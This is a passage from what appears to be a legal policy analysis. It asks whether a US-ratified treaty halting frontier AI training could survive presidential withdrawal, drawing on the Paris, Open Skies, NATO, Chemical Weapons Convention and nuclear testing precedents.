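This protection has a drawback, as the INF case shows. If the president had good evidence that another state was secretly training above the ceiling, he would have to win those votes before he could formally leave, and he might not want to show the evidence to 535 legislators. Galbraith thinks that requiring congressional approval raises its own problems and is "an uphill argument" given past practice. The district court in Goldwater's case did require such approval, but the appeals court overturned that ruling. I know of no reason to expect the present Supreme Court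 to revive the requirement, so relying on the mirror principle to protect a halt would be a large legal risk.

Nevitt and Patel test the climate exit against a framework from Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 opinion on President Truman's seizure of steel mills. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised what he does, and at its "lowest ebb" when Congress has forbidden it. The "zone of twilight" between the two covers cases where Congress has said nothing. Opponents of the exit could argue that the Senate's 1992 vote puts Trump's power at its lowest ebb. Nevitt and Patel doubt that this argument would succeed, because the vote is old and does not mention withdrawal. They place the exit in the twilight zone, where congressional silence tends to favour the president. A recent statute restricting withdrawal would give opponents a much stronger case.

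### Why the courts stay out

In 2018 Koh was fairly hopeful that judges would take the next case. The Supreme Court had since narrowed the political question doctrine in *Zivotofsky v. Clinton*, where it agreed to rule on a foreign affairs dispute between Congress and the president over a passport statute. Koh reasoned that a court could use the same tools to decide who may end a treaty as it uses for any other constitutional question. He also thought that coastal landowners losing property to rising seas would have standing to challenge an exit from the Paris Agreement.

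He sounded more cautious when Schonhardt interviewed him in 2026. Climate change harms everybody, he said, so it is hard for one person to claim an unusual injury. The convention sets no specific duties to cut emissions, which makes it even harder to prove a link between the exit and any particular flood. Bradley expected that even if somebody had standing, the courts would either call the matter a political question or rule for Trump.

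A halt treaty would contain specific duties, which would help a plaintiff. But the injury would be the risk of a catastrophe that has not yet happened and that threatens everyone on Earth. A judge who found the harm from rising seas too general would probably find this one too general.

### Getting back in

In November 2026 eighteen members of the House went to the annual UN climate conference in Türkiye to press for renewed cooperation, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reported. International law would make a return easy. A state rejoins the UN climate convention 90 days after filing its papers and the Paris Agreement 30 days after that, so a president taking office in January 2029 could bring the country back into both within 120 days. Whether the Senate would have to vote again is unsettled in American law.

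Galbraith argues in *Rejoining Treaties* (2020) that the Senate's original resolution of consent survives a president's withdrawal, so a later president can rely on it to ratify the treaty again. Senators often attach conditions to these resolutions, but rarely ones that would make the consent lapse. Presidents already rely on old resolutions, since they sometimes ratify a treaty years after the Senate approved it. US membership of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, is a rough precedent. Ronald Reagan took the United States out, and George W. Bush rejoined in 2003, apparently under the statute that had authorised the original membership.

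She also argues from the separation of powers. A president may choose to leave a treaty, but if leaving also cancelled the Senate's resolution, he could erase another branch's act on his own. And if presidents could leave alone but not return alone, the law would strongly favour leaving.

Her claim has limits. The Senate could word a resolution to cover only one period of membership, two thirds of the Senate could later modify the resolution, and Congress could override it by statute. The other parties also have to be willing, which is simple for a treaty open to all states. But a president could not revive a bilateral treaty, such as the ABM Treaty, if the other party refused.

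The opposing view is that rejoining a treaty requires a new two-thirds vote in the Senate. Free Malaysia Today's *Trump’s withdrawal from bedrock UN climate treaty raises legal questions* (2026) attributes this view to some legal groups, and the Center for Biological Diversity has warned that such a vote would be nearly impossible to win. Its supporters have developed it less fully than Galbraith has hers. The most natural argument for it is that the Senate consented to one ratification, in 1992, and that the consent ended when the president undid it. Michael Gerrard, who directs a climate law centre at Columbia University, says no court has decided the issue. If judges treat leaving a treaty as a political question, they may well treat rejoining it as one too, which would in practice let the president do both.

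### When the next president wants the halt back

Suppose a president takes office in January 2029 and gives a year's notice that day. The United States leaves the halt in January 2030. The next president takes office in January 2033 and rejoins 90 days later, about as fast as the climate convention would allow. American companies could have trained frontier models without an international limit for more than three years, if Congress had also repealed the halt statute or the administration had ignored it. If the first president won a second term, the gap would be more than seven years.

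If Galbraith is right, the new president could restore American membership without another Senate vote, but only in the treaty the Senate had approved. A ban on future training runs would not cover models that companies had trained during the gap, which might by then be stored in several countries. Other governments might demand that the United States destroy or lock up those models before it returned. That obligation would probably need new Senate consent or a new statute, since the Senate's original resolution did not cover it. The other parties might also have resumed training. Nearly every other country stayed in the climate convention when Trump left, but China would have little reason to keep limiting its laboratories while American ones advanced.

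If the contrary view is right, one president could end American participation for good, because thirty-four senators could block a return. By then, companies with profitable new models to protect would be lobbying them. Contested treaties rarely pass. Galbraith found that from 2001 through 2010 the Senate consented to only one treaty on which any senator recorded a vote against. The new president could instead rejoin by congressional-executive agreement, which needs only ordinary majorities in both houses, although the Senate Foreign Relations Committee might resist losing its role.

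Galbraith acknowledges that easy re-entry could let presidents "zig-zag" in and out of treaties. A country that rejoins a climate agreement after four years can start cutting emissions again, though the carbon dioxide it released in the meantime stays in the air for a century or more. But four years outside an AI agreement might be enough to build the system that the halt was meant to prevent. Senators who wanted a halt to last could remove the doubt about re-entry by stating in their resolution that their consent survives a withdrawal, but they would do more for the halt by making the first exit harder.

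## Laws restricting withdrawal from Open Skies and NATO

Congress has passed laws to make it harder for a president to withdraw from the Open Skies Treaty and NATO. A 2019 law required a 120-day wait before a president could give notice of leaving Open Skies, and a 2023 law barred presidents from leaving NATO without legislative approval. Donald Trump disregarded the 2019 law in 2020. In 2026 he said he was considering leaving NATO and claimed he could do so without Congress, but by late November he had not tried.

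### The Open Skies notice rule

The Open Skies Treaty lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. The US Senate consented to it in 1993, and by 2020 it had 34 members, including Russia. Any member could leave on six months' notice. American officials had complained for years that Russia was illegally restricting flights, and some thought Russia learned more from the flights than the United States did.

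In 2019 the House Armed Services Committee proposed cutting off Defense Department money for withdrawing from Open Skies unless the secretaries of defence and state made certain certifications. The Justice Department objected, and Congress put a milder rule into the defence act for fiscal 2020. At least 120 days before the United States notified the other parties to the treaty that it was withdrawing, the two secretaries had to tell Congress that leaving served national security and that they had consulted those parties. Trump signed the act but said in a statement that he would follow the rule only where feasible and consistent with his "exclusive constitutional authorities".

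In April 2020, Anderson and Vaddi warned in *When Can the President Withdraw From the Open Skies Treaty?* that Trump might not feel bound by the rule. On 22 May the secretaries notified both Congress and the treaty's other members. They told Congress that waiting would harm national security and that Congress had no constitutional power to require it.

Because Trump skipped the 120-day wait, the exit took effect on 22 November 2020, after he had lost the election but before Joe Biden took office. Neither Biden nor a majority in Congress supported it, according to the European Leadership Network's *Open Skies* (2020). Had Trump observed the wait, the exit would have fallen in mid-March 2021, and Biden would have had about two months to revoke the notice, as Abraham Lincoln once did with his own notice to end a treaty on armaments on the Great Lakes. Once the exit had taken effect, Biden could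 only rejoin, and Rademaker (2021) argued that every proposed way of doing so without a new Senate vote was either legally unsupportable or impractical.

### The claim of exclusive power

The White House had asked the Justice Department in advance whether Trump could skip the notice period. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020) sets out the advice he received. The executive branch has historically treated the office's opinions as binding, but they do not bind Congress or the courts.

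The office based its argument on the president's duties to carry out treaties and conduct diplomacy. It reasoned that an exit clause gives the country a right to leave, so a president who uses the clause is carrying out the treaty. He is also communicating with foreign governments, and the office held that the country must speak to them with one voice. It relied heavily on *Zivotofsky v. Kerry*, a 2015 case about a statute that let Americans born in Jerusalem have "Israel" recorded as their birthplace in their passports. The Supreme Court struck down the statute because only the president may recognise foreign states, and Congress could not make him contradict himself. The office reasoned that Congress could not delay or obstruct a notice of withdrawal either.

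The office also cited the appeals court in Barry Goldwater's case, which had observed in 1979 that no treaty had ever stayed in force against a president's wishes. But the office knew of no earlier statute that had tried to keep a president in a treaty, so that history is little guide to what would happen if one did. Congress had sometimes ordered presidents to leave agreements. In 1986, for example, it overrode Ronald Reagan's veto and directed the secretary of state to end an air services agreement with South Africa, which he did. The office replied that a president's compliance does not prove that Congress had the right to give the order.

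The most doubtful step is the inference that because the president delivers the notice, he also decides whether to send it. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) notes that scholars generally accept that the president communicates the decision, but that who makes it has long been disputed. Earlier administrations had publicly claimed that a president could leave a treaty if Congress had not restricted him. The 2020 opinion was apparently the first public claim that Congress could not restrict him at all.

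The office conceded that Congress can change a treaty's effect in domestic law. So even under the office's theory, Congress could keep a domestic ban in force after a president withdrew from the treaty the ban was based on.

### The NATO law, clause by clause

Congress took no formal action over the Open Skies exit. Three years later it passed a limit on leaving NATO, section 1250A of the defence act for fiscal 2024, written by Senators Tim Kaine, a Democrat, and Marco Rubio, a Republican. The whole act passed the Senate by 87 votes to 13 and the House by 310 to 118, according to The Washington Times (2023). *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023) notes that the 2020 defence act had already barred the use of funds to leave NATO. But section 1250A appears to be the first statute to prohibit a president from leaving a treaty on his own.

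The law is in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title. Clause (a) bars the president from suspending, terminating, denouncing or leaving the North Atlantic Treaty unless two thirds of the senators present consent or an act of Congress permits it. Such an act would normally need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, plus a majority of the House.

Clause (b) bars using any federal funds to support, "directly or indirectly", a decision to leave. Even a notice of withdrawal, which costs almost nothing to send, would use federal funds, because officials on federal salaries would have to draft and deliver it.

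Clause (c) requires the president to consult the foreign affairs committees of both houses about any initiative to leave NATO. He must also notify them in writing of "any deliberation or decision" as soon as possible, and at least 180 days before acting. The treaty also requires a departing member to give a year's notice to the US government, as keeper of the treaty. If giving that notice counts as denouncing the treaty, a president who obeyed the law would need about 18 months to withdraw.

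Clause (d) bars any inference from the NATO rule that presidents may withdraw from other treaties on their own. Clause (e) keeps the other provisions in force if a court strikes one down. Clause (f) takes its definitions from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The section has no expiry date, sets no penalty for violations, and does not specify who may sue to enforce it.

### Trump's threats in 2026

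The Iran war brought the law close to a test. Several NATO members refused to join the American and Israeli campaign, and some would not let the United States use bases on their territory. In March 2026 Trump said leaving NATO was "certainly something we should think about" and claimed he did not need Congress. The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, disagreed: "I don't think you can make that kind of a decision unilaterally" (Newsmax, *Thune Pushes Back on Trump's NATO Withdrawal Claim*, 2026). Rubio, by then secretary of state, now questioned membership too, asking on Fox News on 31 March, "Then why are we in NATO?" *Does the Constitution Allow the President to Withdraw America from NATO?* (Martin, 2026), a commentary that quotes the interview, argues that Trump may leave despite the statute.

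The next day a reporter asked Trump whether he was considering withdrawal, and he answered, "Oh, absolutely, without question" (The New Republic's *Trump Threatens to Leave NATO*). Many people expected him to announce a withdrawal in a televised address that night. He did not (the Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?*, 2026). In October senior officials said the administration had "no plans" to abandon its NATO allies.

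Section 1250A may have helped keep Trump from withdrawing from NATO, but it is hard to tell how much. Thune's opposition and a split among Republicans would have been obstacles even without it, and Trump may have wanted mainly to pressure the allies.

### At the lowest ebb

Section 1250A expressly prohibits a president from leaving NATO on his own, so one who did would be at the "lowest ebb" of his power, the weakest of the three positions that Justice Jackson set out in the steel seizure case. Earlier treaty exits illustrate the other two. President Polk's power was at its "maximum" in 1846 because Congress had authorised him to end an agreement with Britain over the Oregon Territory. Jimmy Carter was arguably in the "zone of twilight" when he ended the Taiwan treaty, because Congress had asked only for prior consultation, in a non-binding statement.

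The category determines what the president has to prove. In the twilight zone, he can rely on powers he shares with Congress and on Congress's long habit of letting presidents act. If Congress has prohibited the action, he has to show that the Constitution gives the power to him alone. Jackson wanted courts to treat such claims with caution, because when a president wins one, Congress may not legislate on the subject. The Supreme Court apparently first upheld a president in this position in 2015, in the passport case.

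Both sides could use that case. The justices confined their ruling to the recognition of foreign states and declined to endorse exclusive presidential control over diplomacy in general. The Constitution does not mention recognition but expressly gives the Senate a role in making treaties, which makes it harder to argue that legislators have no say in ending them. The president's lawyers would answer that he can dismiss officials whom the Senate has confirmed, even though the Constitution does not mention that power either. They could also cite *Trump v. United States* (2024), a case on presidential immunity from prosecution in which the Supreme Court recognised several exclusive presidential powers. The Congressional Research Service thinks the outcome uncertain, but a president would still much rather defend an exit that Congress had never forbidden.

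### Finding someone who can sue

Judges might never reach that argument. The political question doctrine, which helped to end Goldwater's case, is probably the smaller obstacle. Justice Powell, who provided the fifth vote for dismissal, was willing to decide such a dispute once Congress formally opposed the president, as it has in section 1250A. The Supreme Court's 2012 ruling in the passport dispute would also help a plaintiff, because it left judges to decide whether a statute is constitutional. The government could still cite the four justices in Goldwater's case who thought that courts should not rule on a promise to defend another country by force.

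Standing is harder to establish. A citizen who only wants the president to obey the law lacks standing. Members of Congress usually fail too, as Dennis Kucinich and his colleagues did, because a president who bypasses Congress injures the institution rather than any one member. The Supreme Court has suggested that a whole chamber would have a stronger case for standing if it authorised the suit and could show that the president had nullified its vote.

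The Senate's first version of section 1250A included a procedure for authorising such a suit, but negotiators from the two houses removed it. Either chamber could presumably still sue by majority vote, but the president's party might control both. The New Republic predicted that congressional Republicans would avoid challenging Trump in court.

A private plaintiff might have a better chance. Other statutes give simpler export and procurement rules to companies that deal with NATO countries, and special visas to NATO staff. Someone who lost one of these benefits because of a withdrawal from NATO could point to an injury of their own.

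In September 2026 Jimmy Panetta, a Democrat, and Joe Wilson, a Republican, introduced a NATO Shield Act in the House. *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push ‘NATO Shield’ Bill* (Raufoglu, 2026) reports that the bill would end any withdrawal after 30 days unless Congress approved the withdrawal, and would provide for expedited judicial review. The bill could speed up a case, but Congress cannot waive the constitutional requirement that a plaintiff show an injury.

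### Staying in without keeping the promise

Even a plaintiff who won would get only a court order keeping the United States in the treaty. Under Article 5, NATO's central promise, each member responds to an attack on another with "such action as it deems necessary", so a president could decide that very little was necessary. Anyone who sued over that decision would face the same obstacles, and the president could also claim that the Constitution gives him sole command of the armed forces.

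Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, asked in spring 2026 whether the United States would defend its allies, said the decision "will be left to the president". In June he opened a six-month review of American forces in Europe, according to Scripps News' *Hegseth’s Brussels broadside* (2026). European diplomats feared that Trump would respond to a defeat in November's midterm elections by withdrawing thousands more troops or cutting money for the alliance (VietNamNet's *NATO lo ông Trump giảm cam kết với liên minh*). Trump met NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, on 25 November, and their joint statement announced no decision on troops.

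Clause (a) forbids a president to "suspend" the treaty, but withdrawing troops from Europe would probably not count, because the treaty does not require the United States to keep any particular number there. The political scientist Ian Bremmer argued that if the allies cannot trust the United States to honour Article 5, the alliance is "already broken in the way that matters most" (quoted in The Week's *Trump probably can’t quit NATO but he can wreck it*).

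Congress could retaliate by withholding money, blocking nominations or, at the extreme, impeaching the president. It could also pass a law to replace part of the treaty he had abandoned. After Carter ended the Taiwan treaty, Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which still provides for the sale of defensive weapons to Taiwan. But unlike the treaty, the act does not commit the United States to defend the island.

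### A condition in the Senate's consent

Senators can also try to limit withdrawal before a treaty takes effect, by writing a condition into the resolution of consent. In 1979 some senators wanted a condition that would let a president end SALT II, an agreement with the Soviet Union to limit nuclear weapons, "only with the approval of the Senate". The Office of Legal Counsel objected that the treaty had the same "supreme interests" exit clause as the ABM Treaty, and that only a president could judge whether that clause applied. The Office thought a statute requiring the Senate's approval would be equally unconstitutional. The Senate never voted on the treaty, because Carter asked senators to postpone it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

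No court has settled whether a limit on withdrawal in the Senate's resolution of consent would bind a president. The appeals court in Goldwater's case expressly left the question open. The mainstream view is that a president can withdraw from a treaty alone unless the resolution of consent limits withdrawal, which implies that such a condition could work.

The best argument for the condition is that the Senate may refuse consent, so it may also give consent on terms. A president who dislikes the terms can decline to ratify. The office's own 2020 opinion partly supports this argument. It accepted that Congress may attach requirements to its fast procedure for approving trade agreements, because a president can choose not to use it. It criticised the Open Skies rule for giving the president no "choice or advantage" in return. A resolution of consent, by contrast, lets him ratify a treaty he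 could not otherwise ratify.

The office would reply that such requirements must themselves be constitutional, and that the Senate has no authority to bargain over the power to leave a treaty. It would also object that a president who accepted the condition would bind successors who had not agreed to it. The same objection could be made to any treaty, since every treaty binds later presidents to terms they did not choose. But if withdrawal is an exclusive presidential power, one president probably cannot give it up for the next, and the condition would fail for the same reason as a statute.

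The condition does have a practical advantage over a statute passed later. Section 1250A became law because Biden signed it. A president who planned to leave NATO would have vetoed it, and Congress would have needed enough votes to override the veto. Senators have the most leverage over a new treaty before it is ratified, when 34 of them can refuse consent until the president accepts their terms.

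## The Chemical Weapons Convention and its criminal statute

Senators had this leverage over the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 but did not use it to limit withdrawal. The convention forbids its members to develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they have. The United States signed it in Paris on 13 January 1993. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Senate Executive Report 104-33* recommended consent with 7 conditions and 11 declarations, but the full Senate never voted on that version.

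Supporters and opponents then negotiated for months and produced 33 conditions, agreeing on 28, according to a floor speech in the Congressional Record. The Senate dropped the other five, which the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification* calls "killer" conditions because they would have kept President Bill Clinton from ratifying. On 24 April 1997 the Senate consented to ratification by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed. Clinton ratified the convention the next day, four days before it took effect.

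Two of the 28 conditions concern continued membership. One applies if the president can no longer certify that the Australia Group, an informal association of states with common export controls on chemicals, is working. The other applies if another member's violations threaten American security and continue for more than a year. In either case, the resolution of the U.S. Senate (1997) requires the president to consult senators about a resolution supporting "continued adherence". No condition requires him to consult them about leaving, which the convention allows on 90 days' notice under a "supreme interests" clause like the one in the ABM Treaty.

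In *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Clinton (1997) promised to carry out the conditions "without prejudice to my Constitutional authorities". Donald Trump later made a similar reservation about the Open Skies notice rule. In another of the 28 conditions, the Senate declared that it would approve agreements to limit American armaments in a militarily significant way only as treaties. This would matter to the negotiators of a halt, because senators who regarded it as arms control could cite the declaration against a president who sought approval by ordinary majorities in both houses instead.

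### What the statute added

The convention is not self-executing, so it needed a statute before it could bind private firms. Congress passed the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* about eighteen months later, as part of a large spending law.

The Act's central provision, *Prohibited activities* in the U.S. Code, makes it a crime for "any person" to knowingly develop, produce, acquire, possess, use or threaten to use a chemical weapon. It covers Americans abroad as well as anyone in the United States. A court can imprison an offender for any number of years. If the crime kills someone, the penalty is life imprisonment or death. The government can also ask a court for an injunction against preparations for the crime. An injunction would be especially useful under a halt, since officials would want to stop a training run before it produced a model.

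The Act also authorises rules that make firms keep records and file reports on the chemicals the convention covers. A firm that wilfully fails to do so faces a civil penalty of up to $5,000, which is a small sum for a chemical company. Obstructing an inspection carries a penalty of up to $25,000 a day, and anyone who knowingly commits either offence can be imprisoned for up to a year.

The inspectors come from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. Under the U.S. Code, a plant's owner may refuse them entry for any reason or none, and the government must then get a warrant from a judge. An administrative warrant is enough for a routine visit, but the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause for a challenge inspection, which another member state requests because it suspects a violation. The Senate had required both kinds of warrant in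 its conditions. An FBI agent accompanies the inspectors on most visits.

The Act also narrows some of the treaty's commitments. The president may refuse any inspection he decides could threaten national security, although the convention gives its members no general right to do that. The Act bars inspectors from sending samples to a foreign laboratory. If Congress put a similar national security exception into a halt statute, a president could keep inspectors out of a military data centre without leaving the agreement or asking Congress to change the law.

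### What would survive withdrawal

No president has yet tried to leave the convention, so no court has had to decide which parts of the Act would remain in force after a US withdrawal. For most of them, the answer is fairly clear from the wording.

| Provision | Connection to the convention | Likely effect of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Crime of making, possessing or using chemical weapons | The Act defines the crime in its own terms | Remains until Congress repeals it |
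| Prison terms, civil penalties and injunctions for that crime | They depend on the crime, not on membership | Remain |
| Records and reports | They cover chemicals "subject to the Convention" and serve the international organisation | Doubtful |
| Routine inspections | A warrant requires proof that the convention "is in force for the United States" | End |
| Challenge inspections | Another member requests them under the convention | End |

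The crime would survive a US withdrawal from the convention because Congress slightly changed the treaty's definitions when it copied them. Under the convention, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless someone intends it for purposes "not prohibited under this Convention". The Act instead refers to purposes "not prohibited by this chapter" and lists them, including medicine, farming and protection against chemical attack. A judge could therefore apply the ban without asking whether the United States was still a member. The Act mentions the convention's lists of chemicals, but its definition of a toxic chemical also covers substances not on them. The convention matters directly to one defence, which lets an owner keep seized property if its purpose was lawful under the treaty.

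Congress did not give the armed forces a general exemption either. Federal agencies may hold, transfer and receive chemical weapons only "pending destruction of the weapon", and this exception does not cover making or using them. The Act's definition of a "person" does not name the federal government, but it includes individuals and companies. If a president left the convention and ordered new nerve gas, the officers and contractors who made it would apparently be committing a crime. The president's lawyers might answer that Congress cannot restrict the commander-in-chief in this way, and the president's Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute anyone.

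Withdrawal would weaken the inspection rules much more. Before a judge can issue a routine inspection warrant, officials must state that the convention is in force for the United States, and they could no longer do so. Firms could also argue that they no longer had to file reports, because the reports are meant to inform an organisation the country had left. The FBI could still investigate a suspected crime, but it would lose a regular source of information about where to look.

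If a president withdrew from the treaty, a halt statute modelled on this Act would therefore still ban training above the ceiling, but much of the system for detecting violations would stop working. Congress could avoid this by requiring data centres to report to an American agency, and by letting American inspectors obtain warrants whether or not the treaty was in force.

### Missouri's birds and Bond's chemicals

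The crime could outlast the treaty only if Congress had the power to create it. Congress has only the powers the Constitution gives it, and the Constitution does not mention chemical weapons. The traditional argument that Congress had this power rests on *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), in which Missouri sued to stop a federal game warden from enforcing a law that protected migratory birds. That law implemented a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada. Lower courts had struck down an earlier bird law that did not implement a treaty.

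The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new law. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that Congress may pass laws that are "necessary and proper" for carrying out the government's powers, including the power to make treaties. If the treaty was valid, he wrote, "there can be no dispute about the validity of the statute" (quoted in ASIL's *Supreme Court Limits Holding in Bond, Not Reaching Constitutional Treaty Implementation Authority*). On this reasoning, a treaty can let Congress regulate something it otherwise could not.

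That helps the supporters of a halt while the treaty is in force but could hurt them afterward. If Congress's power to ban large training runs came only from the treaty, an AI company could argue that the ban became unconstitutional when the president withdrew. The Supreme Court has never decided this question. Congress would avoid the question by also basing the statute on another of its powers.

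The court had a chance to reconsider *Holland* in a criminal case about the chemical weapons statute. In 2006 Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her closest friend was pregnant by Bond's husband. She stole an arsenic compound from her employer and ordered another toxic chemical on Amazon. At least 24 times, she spread the chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and door knob. The friend suffered one minor burn, on her thumb, and rinsed it with water. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with possessing and using a chemical weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States*, she pleaded guilty but reserved the right to appeal, and argued that Congress had no power to punish a local assault in this way.

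Bond won in the Supreme Court in 2014, on narrower grounds than her lawyers had hoped for. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in *Bond v. United States* that courts do not read a federal statute as covering purely local crimes unless Congress has clearly indicated that it should. He added that nobody speaking ordinary English would call what Bond did the use of a chemical weapon. Since the statute did not cover her conduct, the majority did not need to decide whether it was constitutional, and *Holland* remained good law.

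Dodge (2014), in *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties*, counted only three justices (Clarence Thomas, Antonin Scalia and Samuel Alito) who would have set enforceable limits on the treaty power. Only Scalia and Thomas would have held that a treaty does not expand Congress's power to legislate. Scalia dismissed Holmes's sentence as an *ipse dixit*, a bare assertion. Rosenkranz (2014), who had urged the court to overrule *Holland*, called Scalia's opinion "a masterpiece". The court has become more conservative since then, so it would be unwise to rest a halt on *Holland* alone.

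An AI company could also raise the issue more easily than the people who tried to sue over treaty withdrawals. In an earlier decision in Bond's case, the Supreme Court held that an individual may challenge a federal law for intruding on powers that belong to the states. A firm facing prosecution for an illegal training run would have an obvious injury and could probably make the same challenge.

### Whether an AI ban needs a treaty

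The Constitution also lets Congress regulate commerce with foreign nations and among the states. The Supreme Court said little about that power in Bond's case because the government had given up its commerce argument in the lower courts. *Bond's Breaches*, a law journal article, says "everything was made to rest on the treaty power" and the Necessary and Proper Clause.

The commerce power has limits. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on carrying guns near schools by five votes to four. In the opinion, reprinted in Oregon State University's *The Commerce Clause*, the Court noted that the law neither regulated a commercial activity nor required any link between the gun and interstate commerce. Congress later passed the ban again, this time requiring such a link, and appeals courts have upheld it.

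A ban on frontier training would be much easier to defend than the first gun law. A company that trains a frontier model buys thousands of chips, many of them made abroad, and usually plans to sell access to the model across the country. Congress may also regulate production within one state if it affects a national market. In 2005 the Supreme Court applied that principle even to marijuana that patients grew for their own use. Congress could further protect the ban from legal challenge by limiting it to training on chips that had crossed a state or national border, which would cover practically every large run.

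Critics say the government already stretches the commerce power too far. In *"Commerce" and the Supreme Court's October 2017 Term*, Seibler (2018) objects that officials treat it as "virtually limitless". A post republished by the Tenth Amendment Center describes a prosecution of Amish people for cutting off other people's beards. The government argued that the commerce power covered the assaults because the tools had once crossed state lines. The Supreme Court could reject such a weak argument and still uphold a ban on training runs that cost millions of dollars.

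A halt statute could therefore probably rest on the commerce power, so Congress would not need a treaty to pass it. If Congress stated in the Act that it was using both the commerce power and its power to implement treaties, the ban would be much more likely to survive a president's withdrawal from the treaty. A ban on research, which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues includes, would be harder to base on the commerce power because some AI research involves no sale and little computing. A rule against publishing such research would also face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. A treaty would not solve the First Amendment problem, because a treaty cannot override the Constitution.

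### Why the ban has lasted

The law was probably not the main reason the United States kept its promise. Chemical weapons had limited military value to a country with nuclear weapons and powerful conventional forces. Before the Senate approved the convention, Congress had set a 2004 deadline for destroying the stockpile. Advanced AI is different because governments expect it to improve intelligence work, cyber operations and weapons. A president who gave it up would also have no obvious substitute.

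The chemical industry's main American trade association supported the treaty, partly because the convention restricts trade with countries that stay outside it. Its members also had little to lose, because the convention's tightest limits apply to a list of weapon agents and their ingredients, most of which, the Arms Control Association noted, had nothing to do with legitimate business. Congress also tried to limit the harm inspections could do to firms. It let them sue the United States if an inspector leaked trade secrets, and it generally kept inspectors away from research data. A halt on frontier AI, by contrast, would ban the product that frontier AI companies most depend on, and its inspectors would probably need to see research data to know what a company was training.

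Destroying the stockpile also made a reversal harder. The convention's deadline of 29 April 2007 replaced the one that Congress had set. The United States obtained a five-year extension, missed that as well, and destroyed its last declared weapons at an army depot in Kentucky in July 2023. The work took more than thirty years and cost tens of billions of dollars. The need to rebuild discourages withdrawal more than that spending does, because the money is gone whether or not the country stays in the convention. A president who wanted a usable arsenal would first have to persuade Congress to pay for new factories and then build them. By contrast, the American military tested a banned type of missile within sixteen days of the INF Treaty's end.

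A halt could copy part of this barrier. If its members dismantled their largest data centres or destroyed the most advanced chips, a government that changed its mind might need years to replace them. Destroying the models would be less reliable, because a single hidden copy could be used to restore a model within hours. Chips would be harder to give up than nerve gas, since they can also run permitted systems for hospitals or banks. If the halt left those chips in place, a laboratory might resume large training runs within weeks of its country's withdrawal.

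## Nuclear tests and TikTok, two bans resting on statute alone

The chemical weapons ban rests on both a treaty and a statute, but Congress has also banned things by statute alone. Two of those bans had very different results. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, even though the statute against testing stopped applying in 1998 and the Senate rejected the treaty against it. Both parties supported a 2024 law against the video app TikTok, and all nine Supreme Court justices upheld it, but the Justice Department never enforced it.

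### How Congress stopped nuclear testing

The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, by the official count in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). A 1963 treaty had banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and a 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Congress went further in 1992, largely because other countries had already stopped testing. Mikhail Gorbachev announced a year-long Soviet moratorium in October 1991, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed it and asked the United States to reciprocate, according to *Decision to End US Nuclear Testing* (2019). France also announced a moratorium, apparently to the surprise of its own military, according to *The CTBT and the Origin of the Moratorium* (2021).

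In June 1992 the House voted 237 to 167 for a one-year moratorium on American nuclear tests, according to the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group. The House version allowed testing to resume if the president certified that a former Soviet republic had tested a nuclear weapon.

Senators Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell wrote the version that became law, as part of a spending act that President George H. W. Bush signed very reluctantly in October 1992. Their amendment stopped tests for nine months and then allowed up to 15 more. It banned underground tests after 30 September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date". The last American test, code-named Divider, was in Nevada on 23 September 1992, days before Bush signed. His successor, Bill Clinton, conducted none of the 15 permitted tests.

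India tested in May 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks. Under the amendment, the first foreign test ended the prohibition, and no clause restores it. Congress rewrote the section in 2013 but kept the sentence about underground tests (U.S. Code, 2026). The ban is therefore still printed in the code, but it ended 28 years ago, and only a voluntary moratorium remains. A president who ordered an underground test of less than 150 kilotons would not violate any statute against testing.

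The trigger was too easy to set off. India's tests gave the United States no obvious military reason to test, but they ended the American ban. The House version would have ended it only after a test in the former Soviet Union. If a halt statute copied the amendment's wording, one illegal training run in any country would permanently free American companies to train above the ceiling.

### The treaty the Senate rejected

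The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, however small, would have replaced this conditional ban with an international obligation. In 1996, while diplomats were still negotiating the treaty, Senators Jon Kyl and Harry Reid proposed loosening the American ban. Clinton's officials replied in a letter, now in the Congressional Record, that the change could delay or derail the talks just as a global ban was within reach.

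Clinton signed the treaty that year and sent it to the Senate in 1997. On 13 October 1999, 48 senators voted for it, 51 voted against and one voted "present", leaving it 19 votes short of the two thirds it needed. The treaty has not taken effect anywhere, because 44 named countries must all ratify it first. Eight of them, including the United States and China, have not done so, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

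The Senate's vote did not restart testing. Later presidents, including Donald Trump in his first term, said they would keep to the moratorium, though by then neither a treaty nor a statute required them to.

### Why the moratorium lasted

In 1993 Clinton set up a programme called stockpile stewardship to replace the tests. It keeps the existing weapons reliable without exploding them. Scientists simulate explosions on computers and carry out subcritical experiments, which stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. They had conducted 34 of these experiments by May 2024. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the programme, asked Congress for $4.2 billion for the relevant research account in fiscal 2026.

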